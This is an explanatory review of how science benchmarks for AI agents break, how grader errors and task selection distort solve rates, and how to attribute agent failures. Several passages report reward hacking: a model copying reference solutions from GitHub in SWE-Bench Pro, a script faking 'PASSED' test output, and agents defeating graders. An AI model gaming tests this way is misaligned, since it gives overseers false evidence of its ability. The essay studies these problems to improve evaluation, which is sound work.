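*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used language models in a similar way on two science benchmarks. The developers of ScienceAgentBench confirmed 12 of the problems the team reported, some of which made tasks unsolvable. The team's automated auditor found 10 of those 12. It also found 15 of 24 known problems in a set of 50 bioinformatics tasks from BixBench. Checking those 50 tasks cost less than $15, but a task that passes an automated audit can still be broken.

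In biology, an auditor can sometimes check the answer key by calculation. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) examined 193 questions about published single-cell studies. For 22 of them, a reference statistic could determine the answer from the data supplied to the agent. In 4 of the 22 (18%), the data did not support the official answer. An agent that analyzed the data correctly would fail those four questions, while one that guessed or recalled the official answer would pass. The sample is small, and the rate could differ for the other 171 questions.

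### Keeping the tasks that models fail

Benchmark designers often want tasks that current models can't solve. Selecting for failure, however, also selects for broken tasks. Suppose designers have 1,000 candidate tasks, of which 5% are broken, and that the models fail 20% of the sound ones and all the broken ones. If the designers keep only the failed tasks, they have

$$50+0.20\times950=240$$

tasks, of which 50 are broken. The share of broken tasks has risen from 5% to 21%, although nobody made any new mistakes.

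More generally, if a share $b$ of the candidates is broken and the models fail a share $f$ of the sound tasks, the broken share after selection is

$$\frac{b}{b+(1-b)f}.$$

The problem grows as models improve, because they fail fewer of the sound tasks but still fail the broken ones:

| Sound tasks that models fail | Tasks kept, of 1,000 | Broken share of the kept tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 525 | 10% |
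| 20% | 240 | 21% |
| 10% | 145 | 34% |
| 5% | 98 | 51% |

These faults also limit future scores. In the example with 240 tasks, a model that solved half of the sound ones would score 40%, and a perfect model would score 79%. To reduce the share of broken tasks to its original 5%, an audit would have to find 40 of the 50 without discarding any sound ones.

The same thing happens in an old benchmark as scores approach 100%, even if nobody selects the tasks, because the remaining failures are in effect a selected set. Opus 4.5 had ten failures left on CORE-Bench, and only two remained after the corrections.

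Harbor-Index, a benchmark of difficult agent tasks from many fields, shows how much filtering may be necessary. Shi and colleagues started with 6,627 tasks and kept the 1,311 that three leading models passed in at most a third of 18 attempts. A language model then rejected tasks whose tests did not match their instructions or whose difficulty seemed artificial, leaving 307. After further human review and repairs, 82 remained. The reviewers judged that about a third of the hardest candidates were broken.

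Some of those faults came from converting the original benchmarks to a common format. In all four GAIA2 tasks that reached human review, the converted software never triggered the events that the grader was waiting for, so every attempt would run out of time. The best agent on the final benchmark, GPT-5.5 in Codex, passed 28.0% of the tasks. Because of the audit, this score is better evidence that the tasks are hard than the same score on the 1,311 unfiltered tasks would have been.

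Selection can be even stricter than that. Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, studied 125 software and command-line tasks that no agent had passed honestly. They had records of ordinary attempts, runs of the reference solutions, empty submissions and attempts by agents told to pass by any means. They checked for each problem in a fixed order and stopped at the first one that applied:

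| Finding | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The reference solution fails | 14 |
| Infrastructure problems cause at least half of the failures | 8 |
| An agent can pass only by defeating the grader | 4 |
| None of the above, and the reference solution passes | 78 |
| Too little evidence to decide | 21 |

The records show a clear fault in 26 tasks, or 21%. Some of the 21 undecided tasks may be sound, so the records don't support a figure of 38%, which counts all of them as broken. Two tasks that would both appear on a leaderboard as 0% failed in different ways. One was faulty, and all 18 attempts at it ended in an infrastructure failure before the agent had done any real work. The other had 33 failed attempts, a working reference solution and no sign of widespread technical trouble.

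The 78 tasks in the table are the best candidates for real difficulty, but the evidence for them is limited. For 53 of them, the evidence includes only one run of the reference solution. A single pass shows that the grader accepts that solution, but not that it would accept a different correct one. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues therefore do not claim that all 78 tasks are inherently hard.

Their data also show that you can't tell from a pass rate why a task is hard. Among the tasks that reviewers had rejected from the benchmark, agents passed 17% of attempts on ambiguous tasks and 18% on broken or unstable ones. A sound but difficult task could easily have the same pass rate.

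### Errors that raise scores

Graders can also pass wrong work. Zhang and colleagues found an extreme case in ComtradeBench, a benchmark in which agents download and clean simulated trade records. The grader checked the format of the submission and the agent's description of its own work, but never compared the records with the correct ones. It gave a set of invented records 0.987 out of 1, the same score as the correct set. An empty submission with a tidy log scored 0.648.

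The scaffold hid differences between the models because it repeated failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the result itself. A simple script with no language model therefore scored almost as well as the leading models. Zhang and colleagues left these decisions to the models and compared the submitted records with the true ones. Scores then ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for two older open-weight models. Changing only the scaffold or only the grader would not have revealed these differences.

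In SWE-Bench Pro, some agents copied answers, including one leading model that took reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks it had passed. When Dan and colleagues blocked access to GitHub, the model passed only 237 of those tasks. They also wrote a script that changed no source code but replaced the program that runs the tests with one that prints "PASSED", and the original grading system gave it full marks.

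Whether such errors matter more than wrongly failed attempts depends on the score. Let $q$ be the true share of correct attempts, $a$ the chance that the grader rejects a correct one, and $c$ the chance that it accepts an incorrect one. The measured solve rate is

$$R=(1-a)\,q+c\,(1-q),\qquad\text{so}\qquad q=\frac{R-c}{1-a-c}.$$

Suppose the measured solve rate is 20% and the grader rejects 10% of correct attempts. If it accepts no incorrect attempts, the true rate is 22.2%. If it accepts 5% of them, the true rate is 17.6%. The two kinds of error cancel out if it accepts 2.5%. When the solve rate is low, most attempts are incorrect, so accepting even a small share of them has a large effect on the score. An audit that checks only failures misses the wrongly accepted attempts, so it can make a score seem too low when it is too high.

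### How to tell an unfair task from a hard one

Several checks can distinguish a faulty task from one that is too hard for current agents. Most involve examining the task directly, because either kind of task can have a low pass rate.

| Check | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Run the reference solver several times in a fresh environment | A broken solution, or an answer that changes between runs |
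| Submit an empty answer and an invented one | A grader that rewards format instead of results |
| Ask an expert who has not seen the solution to work from the instructions | A missing or contradictory requirement |
| Recalculate the official answer from the data given to the agent | An answer that the data do not support |
| Read failed attempts in full | A correct answer that the grader rejected |
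| Run the same model in another scaffold | An obstacle specific to one set-up |

Repeated runs of the reference solver can reveal variation that the first few runs missed. For one CORE-Bench task, the developers' original three runs all gave the same answer. Several agents later gave different answers without any visible mistake in their work. Nadgir and colleagues then ran the code twice more and found that its result varied. When capable agents keep failing a task with apparently sound work, the answer key is worth rechecking.

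A reviewer judging a failed attempt has to assess the agent's method separately from its grade. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026), an audit of a data-engineering benchmark, attributes a failure to the agent if the agent chose the wrong data source or misunderstood what a missing value meant. It attributes the failure to the benchmark if the agent's calculation was right and the official answer contained duplicate rows. Nadgir and colleagues used a similar rule. They let a failure stand if the agent ran the paper's code correctly but then calculated the wrong quantity, and they changed the task or the grading if both steps were correct.

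Reviewers need the complete record of an attempt to judge whether it was wrongly rejected. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots, one language-model reviewer found 8 wrongly rejected attempts instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10. For an agent that runs experiments, a complete record would include every request, result and error message.

Simulated laboratories also need checks on which experiments they allow and what their replies reveal. Wan and Zhu looked for "coverage gaps", cases in which their laboratory twin rejected an experiment that a real laboratory could run and that mattered for the score. Such a gap can make a sound research plan fail. Wan and Zhu also looked for replies that gave away the explanation, which can let a poor plan pass.

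Finally, reviewers should check where failed attempts ended. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues point out that a task can have a working solution and a sound grader while agents spend most of their effort installing software. If most attempts at a biology task end during installation or at a token or time limit, the task may well be hard for agents, but the failures provide little evidence about their ability in biology.

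## What do agents do wrong when the failure is their own?

If the task, the grader and the set-up are sound, the agent is responsible for the failures that remain. The record of an episode often shows which skill the agent lacked, while a solve rate doesn't. An evaluator can compare the evidence the answer required with the evidence the agent gathered. If some is missing, the agent chose its experiments badly or stopped too early; otherwise, it failed to use what it had. The evaluator can then test this diagnosis by changing one condition, such as supplying the missing data, and running the agent again.

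### Evidence needed and evidence gathered

*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on artificial organisms. Each organism is a simulated network of 20 genes that controls three visible traits. A hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity, makes at least one trait abnormal. The agent can run 31 experiments, in which it can raise or lower a gene's activity, block a gene, and switch on external signals. It must then name the fault before proposing a treatment.

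Agents were better at treating the organisms than at diagnosing them. Given 20 organisms of medium difficulty, Claude Opus 4.6 restored all of them to health but correctly diagnosed only 55%. Changing a gene downstream of the fault can compensate for it, so a treatment can work even if the diagnosis is wrong.

Because the researchers knew each network, they could simulate every possible fault under every permitted experiment. In 7 of 60 organisms, no experiment could distinguish the true fault from some rival fault. In 43 organisms, experiments could rule out at least one rival that fitted the initial symptoms. Agents ran such an experiment in 91% of their sessions on these 43 organisms, usually long before they committed to an answer, but only 30% of those sessions ended in a correct diagnosis.

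This doesn't quite prove that the agents had all the evidence they needed. Some organisms have several rivals, and ruling out one leaves the others. The simulation also assumed the network was known, but the agents had to learn it from the same 31 experiments. No scripted solver in the study comes close to solving the task.

Gogleva and colleagues therefore changed the task. They took records of real sessions, almost all by Opus 4.6, and cut each off just before the diagnosis. Seven models then read the same records with varying amounts of help.

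| What the model received | Accuracy across the seven models |
|---|---|
| One decisive result, two possible faults, and the result each predicts | 97% to 100% |
| The full record, two possible faults, and the results each predicts | 88% to 100% |
| The full record and two possible faults | 51% to 74% |
| The full record only | 37% to 77% |

The models could find a decisive result in a long record and interpret it. They were less accurate when they had to work out for themselves what each fault would do to the organism. The weakest model, choosing between two faults, did about as well as guessing at random.

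The last row is not really worse than the one above it, because a guess among roughly forty possible faults would almost never be right. In that row, the best model named the fault in 77% of the records, so most records contained enough evidence to identify it. In their own sessions on the same organisms, the models' accuracy had ranged from 9% to 58%. The weaker models' trouble therefore came partly from the experiments they chose.

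### Four levels of error

In Causal Discovery Bench, where agents buy data to find the direct causes of an outcome, Liu and colleagues traced each wrong answer about a candidate cause to the evidence the agent had on it. They distinguish four levels, which the task requires in this order:

1. Design an experiment that isolates the direct effect of one candidate.
2. Cover every candidate.
3. Make each sample large enough to detect an effect.
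4. Resolve evidence that conflicts.

The first three levels count as experimental design. In the linear setting, 94.4% of the errors that could be attributed to a level arose in these three, compared with 84.5% in the nonlinear setting. Of 3,643 linear errors, 62% occurred when the agent had never experimented on the candidate, 21% when it had no experiment that could isolate the direct effect, and 11% when its samples were too small.

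These figures mostly describe one model, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 2,876 of the errors in the breakdown by model and three other models together made 215. The mix of errors also depends on the causal structure. Experiments that failed to hold other variables fixed accounted for 1% of errors when no cause acted through another variable and 44% when some did.

To check the attribution, Liu and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.6 the data instead of making it design the experiments. In one version, each experiment changed one candidate cause and held the others fixed. A second version had the same amount of data but let the other variables respond, so an indirect cause could look like a direct one. The model found exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 cases with the controlled data and in 9 of the same 15 with the uncontrolled data.

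The model could have bought more data in both versions, so the second result suggests it often fails to notice when its evidence can't answer the question. But the sample is small. Even if only five cases had different outcomes in the two versions, all five would favor the same version by chance one time in sixteen.

The 94.4% also depends on what counts as evidence. Liu and colleagues counted only experiments, although agents had also bought passive observations. The observation-only script described earlier showed that a regression on such data can be enough to find the right answer. The researchers ran that regression on the data each agent had bought and, whenever the result was right, counted the agent as having the evidence it needed. The share of errors in the first three levels then fell from 94.0% to 31.3% (the starting figure is not 94.4% because some episodes lacked the raw data).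 The share in which the agent had the evidence but failed to reach the right answer rose from 2.4% to 65.0%.

Liu and colleagues treat the second calculation as an upper bound because the agents never ran the regression. Still, it implies that agents mainly need to analyze the data they already have, whereas the first count implies that they mainly need to design better experiments. The second diagnosis is closer to what Gogleva and colleagues found.

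The effect of basic statistical tools supports the second reading. With four such tools, agents on the lowest budget did better than agents without tools on a budget 125 times as large. They did so by analyzing observations that used little of the budget, and still ran hardly any controlled experiments. The basic interface offers no way to run calculations, so an agent without the tools would have had to work through a regression in its own reasoning. Some of these errors are therefore due to the set-up. A different set of tools, for checking causal structure, made no difference.

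Written instructions changed the agents' experiments more directly. Liu and colleagues gave three models a five-step procedure. The version for nonlinear tasks tells the agent to:

1. take a sample of observations;
2. test each candidate while holding the others fixed;
3. try at least four settings of each cause that passes;
4. spend the remaining money where it reduces uncertainty most;
5. stop once the causes and the shapes of their effects are clear.

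In the linear setting, the three models ran no controlled experiments before they were given the procedure. With it, they ran between 2.7 and 4.5 per episode and found the exact causes in 87%, 73% and 40% of episodes. GPT-6 Astra, which runs controlled experiments without being told to, reached 100%.

Liu and colleagues conclude that "the behavior is installable; the capability is not". The linear results support this only partly, because two other models that run controlled experiments unprompted reached just 60% and 53%, lower than two of the models that had the procedure. The nonlinear results support it more clearly. The procedure cut the median error of three weaker models' effect curves from 0.51 to 0.25, but all eight stronger models had errors of 0.12 or less without it.

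### When confirming tests can't reveal a mistake

An agent can run many experiments and still learn nothing if its hypothesis and the truth predict the same result each time. Peter Wason's 1960 experiment is the classic example. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to discover the rule behind them by proposing other triples. Many guessed "even numbers increasing by two" and tried triples such as 8, 10, 12. The actual rule was any increasing sequence, so every triple that fit their guess also fit the rule.

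Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026), in *FALSIFYBENCH*, turned this into a test for language models, with categories of words instead of numbers. The model might see a bat, a seabird and a tarsier and have to discover that the rule is "animals". Let $H$ be the set of things that fit the model's hypothesis and $R$ the set that fits the true rule. A test item $x$ refutes the hypothesis only if it belongs to one set and not the other:

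$$(x\in H\ \text{and}\ x\notin R)\quad\text{or}\quad(x\notin H\ \text{and}\ x\in R).$$

| Hypothesis when the rule is "animals" | Items that fit the hypothesis | Items that don't fit it |
|---|---|---|
| Too narrow: "vertebrates" | Never refute it | Can refute it (an octopus) |
| Too broad: "living things" | Can refute it (an oak) | Never refute it |
| Partly overlapping: "things that fly" | Can refute it (a kite) | Can refute it (a dog) |
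| Separate: "plants" | Always refute it | Can refute it (a dog) |

An agent that tests only cases that fit its hypothesis can't discover that the hypothesis is too narrow, although these are the only tests that can show it is too broad. FalsifyBench games start with examples from a narrow category, which makes an overly narrow first guess likely.

Twelve models played 100 games of up to 20 turns, and those that ran more confirming tests, in which they tried items they expected to fit, solved fewer games (rank correlation −0.78). GPT-5.2-Chat solved the most games, 75%, and only 27% of its tests were confirming. Among the models without extended reasoning, that share was between 66% and 82%, and none solved more than 41% of games.

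Opus 4.7 followed the same pattern in DiscoverPhysics, where it missed an oscillating force because its measurements were too short to contradict its hypothesis of a static law.

An agent can choose good tests and still fail because it never considers the right kind of hypothesis. In 92% of the games that GPT-5.2-Chat lost, it proposed at least one rule about spelling, such as the number of vowels in a word, though lost games also last longer, which gives a model more turns to propose such a rule. Wiemann and colleagues found that, of the two best agents in DiscoverPhysics, GPT-5.5 failed mostly because it did not consider the right kind of law, while the failures of Opus 4.7 were spread more across experimental design and checking its own work.

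### Results that agents leave unused

The broadest study of agents' scientific reasoning covers eight domains. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, had agents:

- run molecular simulations;
- build model surfaces for catalysis;
- train models to predict material properties;
- operate an atomic force microscope;
- plan chemical syntheses;
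- identify molecules from spectra;
- identify ions in solution;
- infer the layout of electrical circuits.

They made more than 25,000 runs with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 labeled each step in a sample of transcripts with a category such as hypothesis, test, evidence or change of belief, and drew links between the steps. A program then searched the resulting graphs for patterns. In 68% of the transcripts, the agent collected evidence that it never used. In 26%, it revised a hypothesis after finding evidence against it.

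In one run, Sonnet 4.5 had to identify a molecule from its spectra and suspected an isopropyl ester. A simulated spectrum of that ester showed a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum showed three. The agent wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", then dismissed the mismatch as a simulation error and submitted the isopropyl ester.

Such cases are plainly bad reasoning, but the two percentages are harder to interpret. An agent can leave a result unused because it is irrelevant. Unused evidence was most common (82%) in routine computational and instrument work, where the agents did best, and least common (60%) in tasks that required hypothesis testing. Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of the three models, had the highest rates of both unused evidence (81%) and revision after refutation (41%). It made more tool calls than the others, so it had more results to leave unused.

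The 26% is a share of all transcripts, including those where nothing contradicted the agent's first idea, so it does not mean that agents ignored 74% of refutations. Contradictions that the agent never resolved are a more direct sign of stubbornness, and they appeared in 8% to 24% of transcripts, depending on the model.

The study tested older models, GPT-4o from 2024 and two others from 2025, and allowed only 20 to 40 model calls per run, far fewer than a typical attempt at BixBench3 uses. When a conversation outgrew the model's context window, the scaffold cut earlier tool results to 100 characters. In long runs, the agent may therefore have ignored evidence because the scaffold had cut it.

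Ríos-García and colleagues also started agents partway through an earlier successful run. In routine work, one or two steps from that run raised the success rate. In identifying molecules and ions and in planning syntheses, agents improved only when they received all but the last step or two, by which point they had been given most of the answer.

### The limits of reading transcripts

Three experts checked the labels in 25 of the transcripts from the eight-domain study and agreed with the labeling model on 95.7% of items. But they checked only the labels and links the model had produced, which would not reveal links it had missed. The model was instructed to leave out any link it was unsure of, and evidence without a link counts as unused. The study may therefore count some evidence as unused when the agent did use it.

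Failure labels can also attribute a fault in the task to the agent. Wiemann and colleagues classified every failure by the two best agents in DiscoverPhysics according to the ability the agent lacked. In the two worlds with a fractional force, however, an agent that failed despite giving an accurate law may not have lacked any ability.

An early error can also hide later ones, because an agent that never tests a candidate cause can't misread the result. In Liu and colleagues' budget comparison, errors from untested candidates disappeared at the largest budget, but the share of errors from testing candidates without proper controls rose from 6% at the lowest budget to 81% at the largest. The 81% is a rough figure because only 16 errors remained. At the lowest budget, the agents tested so little that their difficulty with controls barely showed.

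The hardest problem is telling the causes of failure from things that merely accompany it. Gogleva and colleagues found that agents diagnosed 71% of organisms correctly when they had pushed the faulty component both up and down, and 4% when they had pushed it in only one direction. Testing in both directions may help, but an agent that already suspects the right gene is also likely to test it more thoroughly. Agents could switch signals on but not off, so organisms with a faulty signal could never be in the group tested in both directions. The agents' written reasoning doesn't reliably show why they succeeded or failed either, because an agent may use a result without mentioning it or give a reason that did not affect its choice.

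Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that attributing an agent's failure to something earlier in the episode requires an experiment on that episode. The evaluator restores the agent and its environment to a point partway through, changes only the suspected cause, and lets the agent continue. In the version described in *CausalFlow* (2026), the evaluator replaces one step of a failed episode and reruns everything after it. The step counts as responsible for the failure if any of $K$ replacements leads to success.

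That rule can wrongly identify a harmless step as the cause of a failure if the agent behaves randomly. Suppose a rerun from some step succeeds 20% of the time, whatever replaces that step. With five replacements, the chance of at least one success is $1-0.8^5=67\%$. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reduces this problem by measuring how much changing one step shifts the distribution of outcomes.

A restored episode can diverge from the original run if the saved copy omits part of the environment's state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 intermediate states of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes fail at random, then continued each from its saved copy with a fixed script. Runs from the same saved state always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states at a 5% tool failure rate and in 20 at a 20% rate. The saved copies had left out the position in the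 random number sequence. Once the researchers included it, every copy matched the original.

The differences never changed the final grade in this test, which involved no language model, so their effect on real attributions is unknown. An evaluator can check for them by first rerunning an episode with nothing changed. In a simulated laboratory with noisy measurements, the evaluator also has to save the state of the noise generator, or the agent may receive different data after the restart.

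## Does a low solve rate mark a lasting limit?

Even when the agent itself causes a failure, a later model may not repeat it. Between May and September 2026, one line of models went from solving about a tenth of a set of scientific tasks to solving almost two thirds. The same models hardly improved on other tests. A formula from educational testing shows why a low solve rate can't be used to tell how much later models will improve.

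### Equal gains, unequal scores

Test theory treats the chance of solving a task as a function of the gap between the test taker's ability $\theta$ and the task's difficulty $b$. In its simplest form, the *logistic model*,

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta-b=\ln\frac{P}{1-P}.$$

An agent whose ability is 2 units below a task's difficulty succeeds 12% of the time. If it gains 2 units, its ability equals the difficulty and it succeeds 50% of the time. Another 2 units raises its success rate to 88%. The same gain has a much smaller effect on the score of an agent that starts further behind. Improving from 6 units short to 4 units short raises the success rate only from 0.2% to 1.8%, which someone watching the score might mistake for no progress.

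A score of 12% can therefore be two ordinary steps away from 88%, but only if the tasks are about equally hard. Suppose instead that an agent always solves 12% of the tasks and the rest lie 8 units above its ability. A gain of 4 units would then raise its score to only 14%. Repeated attempts help distinguish these cases, as with the two agents compared earlier. Occasional successes spread over many tasks suggest that a much higher score may be close.

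The formula gives the size of a step. Working out how long a step takes requires results from successive models on the same tasks.

### The record

The best-controlled series of results comes from a benchmark of 70 research workflows contributed by scientists, such as classifying how lakes on the Greenland ice sheet drain. The leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science* includes three successive Claude Opus models, all tested in Claude Code at maximum effort, with three attempts per task. The last column is calculated as if all the tasks were equally hard.

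| Model | Release date (2026) | Solve rate | Ability minus difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 28 | 10.5% | −2.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 24 | 30.0% | −0.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 22 | 63.3% | 0.5 |

On the logistic scale, the second gain is nearly the same size as the first (1.4 against 1.3 units), though it is much larger in percentage points (33 against 20). Each took about two months. OpenAI's models improved faster. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, solved 22.4%, and GPT-6 Astra, released eight weeks later, solved 68.1%, a gain of 2 units.

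The Terminal-Bench team, which built the benchmark, deliberately made the starting solve rate low. It accepted 70 of 920 proposed tasks and calibrated them to be hard for Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of those two models' failures during selection will have been due to chance, and their successors were unlikely to repeat all of them. Part of the later rise in solve rates may therefore come from how the team chose the tasks.

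Older benchmarks have results over a longer period, though under looser conditions. *ScienceWorld* is a text-based world of elementary-school experiments. An agent might have to find the boiling point of an unknown substance using a thermometer and a stove. According to Ai2's *Evaluating agents for scientific discovery* (2026), the best models scored below 10% in 2022, although they earned an A on a written exam covering the same concepts. By early 2025, leading models scored in the low 80s.

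Ai2 released a harder test, *DiscoveryWorld*, in 2024. It has 120 tasks set on an imaginary planet, where an agent might have to trace the cause of an outbreak or find the equation that governs a reactor. In the original paper, *DISCOVERYWORLD* (2024), 11 scientists attempted the tasks. All of them solved some tasks, but only one solved several of the hardest. Agents at the time completed 60% or more of the short exercises that tested a single skill, such as measuring an object, but did poorly on whole investigations. In April 2026, Ai2 reported that the best systems scored about 20% on the two harder levels and scientists with advanced degrees scored about 70%.

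Peter Jansen, who led the development of both benchmarks, pointed out that the best systems of a year earlier had failed most of the easy problems, and asked "how likely is it that they're much better today?" The record above suggests it is quite likely. Going from 20% to 70% takes 2.2 units, and the Opus models gained 2.7 units on Terminal-Bench-Science in four months. Units may not be equivalent across benchmarks, so this gain can't be used to forecast scores on DiscoveryWorld. Still, a 20% solve rate from last year is weak evidence of what current models can do.

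The most famous rise in scores is on Humanity's Last Exam, a question test, not a multi-turn one, with 2,500 expert-level questions from many disciplines. Phan and colleagues, who released it in January 2025, reported a best score of 8%. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists 74.2% with tools for the model of that name, released in November 2026. The tools account for some of the difference. A summary of Anthropic's April 2026 results, *Humanity's Last Exam*, lists Claude Mythos Preview at 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with web search and code execution.

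Web access also lets a model find leaked answers. By September 2026, Anthropic was blocking more than 70 web addresses during the exam, including archives and a translation service that could serve copies of blocked pages. Blocking doesn't help if the model saw the answers in training. Scores on GPQA, an older question test, rose just as steeply. *FrontierScience* (2026) reports that GPT-4 scored 39% on it in 2023 and GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later, compared with 70% for experts.

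Claude Mythos Preview scored 30% in April 2026 on the BioMysteryBench questions that human experts could not solve. Claude Mythos 5 scored 46.1% in June, according to a reader's extract from its *System Card*. In July, after removing six of the 23 questions, Anthropic reported 46.5% for the same model. The removed questions were therefore about as hard for Mythos 5 as the rest, and a change of questions can't explain most of the rise since April.

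Progress then slowed. In September, Opus 5, a July model, still had the highest score, 51.8%. The newer Mythos 5.1 scored 44.1%, so there was no further rise. With 17 questions left, each one is worth almost 6 points, so the difference between the two models could easily be chance.

### Reasons to expect some limits to last

These histories are a biased sample of benchmarks. Jansen says that Ai2's benchmarks tend to become popular a year or two after release, when models begin to catch up with them. If that is generally true, people mostly remember the benchmarks that models caught up with, and rarely write about those on which scores stayed low. Current scores have the opposite bias. Terminal-Bench plans to retire tasks that agents solve reliably and to calibrate each release against the newest models, so its headline score could stay low for years while agents improve.

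A fairer method is to compare two models on every test they share. The table compares Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The first row comes from the Terminal-Bench-Science leaderboard, and the others come from Anthropic's July results.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Gain in logistic units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 10.5% | 30.0% | 1.3 |
| BioMysteryBench, questions experts did not solve | 42.4% | 49.4% | 0.3 |
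| Analysis of spatial gene data | 66.6% | 72.5% | 0.3 |
| Analysis of single-cell gene data | 58.2% | 60.6% | 0.1 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | 59.6% | 61.1% | 0.1 |

The last column varies by a factor of more than ten, whereas it would be constant if ability were a single number and every test fitted the logistic model. Anthropic may have improved some skills much more than others. The tests with slower progress may also contain questions that no agent can answer, or tasks that vary so widely in difficulty that a gain in ability brings few new ones within reach. Whatever the reason, one can't apply the rate of progress on one benchmark to another.

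Agents have improved slowly at drawing conclusions from medical research. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) compares agents' conclusions with those of published systematic reviews. Its score, which has a maximum of 1, combines how many of the agent's claims are correct with how much of the review's conclusion they cover. The best score at the benchmark's release was 0.337. In September 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411, but the other six new models scored between 0.299 and 0.324, below the best score at release. The September set included newer reviews, so the comparison isn't exact, but scores rose far less than on Terminal-Bench-Science.

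Training on similar tasks can also raise a score without an equal gain on other kinds of work. The Terminal-Bench team wants its benchmark to create "a feedback loop between scientific needs and AI development", and its tasks are public, so developers can train models on work of the same kind. An agent that gets better at these workflows is more useful to the scientists who do them, but it may not be any better at workflows that nobody has turned into tasks. Lorup found when training a small model that a higher score can come with worse experimental habits.

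### Hidden rules and long campaigns

Finding a hidden rule over a long series of experiments looked like a lasting weakness in 2025. *UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models in three invented worlds. In one, agents crossed alien organisms with three sets of genes to work out how traits are inherited. People scored higher than all the models, and the models' scores fell as the number of hidden rules grew. Letting agents decide how long to explore did not reliably help. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained about 4 points in two of the worlds, while Qwen3-235B lost more than 6 in the third, where it tended to stop early.

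Newer models have done much better on at least one test of this kind. ARC-AGI-3 puts an agent in unfamiliar games without telling it the rules or the goal, and scores how efficiently it completes the levels compared with people. Anthropic's July document reports the ARC Prize Foundation's scores of 1.5% for Opus 4.8, 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Opus 5. The games were not fully public, so memorization is an unlikely explanation, though practice on similar games could have helped.

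In the November 2026 results from Openhagen Worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol did well on the levels with extra hidden structure but failed all eight of the very long campaigns about inferring rules, which the reference solver could solve. Eight failures are too few to establish a lasting limit, because they are compatible with a true solve rate of up to 31%. On the logistic scale, that is less than 1 unit below 50%.

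### Ladders, ceilings and reruns

Designers can make a low score more informative by publishing results at several levels of difficulty. Lorup reports success at each level of Openhagen Worlds, with the reference solver as a ceiling:

| Level | Reference solver | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 97.8% | 58.3% | 35.8% |
| Harder, first step | 92.6% | 49.1% | 16.1% |
| Harder, second step | 91.1% | 32.1% | 3.6% |
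| Harder, third step | 91.0% | 26.7% | 5.4% |
| Campaigns of 3 stages | 94.2% | 46.7% | 11.7% |
| Campaigns of 5 stages | 92.3% | 31.8% | 10.7% |
| Campaigns of 8 or more stages | 92.1% | 10.7% | 4.5% |

The two models look similarly weak on the longest campaigns. Flash is well ahead on the easier levels, though part of its lead may come from its higher token limit. If a future model improves, the gain should appear on the middle levels first, because scores on the longest campaigns are too close to zero to move much.

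The highest achievable score matters most when agents' scores stop rising. If an agent levelled off at 50% on Openhagen Worlds, it would still have much room to improve, because a program with the same information solves more than 90%. It is unclear how far Opus 5 could improve on its 51.8% on the hardest biological questions, because some of the remaining questions may have no answer in the data.

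Designers also need to rerun old models whenever the conditions change. In September, Anthropic restricted which software packages and websites an agent could use on BioMysteryBench and retested several older models. Claude Sonnet 5's score on the questions experts did not solve rose from 34.1% to 39.4%, which Anthropic attributes to noise. Mythos 5.1 scored less than 5 points higher than Sonnet 5 under the same conditions, but the gap would have seemed to be 10 points if Sonnet 5 had not been retested.

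Scores can differ even more between evaluators. Fable 5.1 solved 40% of Terminal-Bench-Science on the public leaderboard and 52.6% in Anthropic's own test. Anthropic's figure for Fable 5.2 is 74.6%, so the gain is 22 points, rather than the 35 points found by comparing it with the leaderboard score. On CORE-Bench, a new scaffold and corrected grading more than doubled one model's score.

Rerunning old models on a new version of a benchmark can connect its scores to those from the old version. Between versions 2.1 and 3.0 of Terminal-Bench's general benchmark, Fable 5 fell from 83.8% to 33.8% and Opus 4.8 from 78.9% to 21.1%. On the logistic scale, version 3.0 is harder by 2.3 units for Fable 5 and 2.6 for Opus 4.8. These estimates are close enough to place later scores on roughly the same scale as the old ones. Reruns cost money (a full run of Terminal-Bench-Science cost about $7,000 with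 Opus 5 and $386 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) and are possible only while the old model is still available.

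## What does a solve rate say about doing research without supervision?

Comparable scores show how fast agents improve on a fixed set of tasks, but not whether a laboratory could leave an agent to do research alone. An agent works *autonomously* if no person chooses its method, catches its errors or picks the best of its outputs. Nobody helps the agent during a typical benchmark episode, but a solve rate usually measures autonomy on only part of the research, because people have done some of it before the episode starts and the grader does some after it ends.

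### What benchmarks leave out

An agent doing research without supervision would have to choose its own question. BixBench3 asks agents to reanalyze the data of published studies, but it prescribes both the analyses and the methods. Koch and colleagues note that it therefore doesn't test whether an agent can decide which analyses are worth doing. They prescribe the work because the grader compares the agent's files with the published ones, so an agent that chose a different but valid method could lose marks. Automatic grading works best when there is only one way to do the work, and such tasks leave the agent little to decide.

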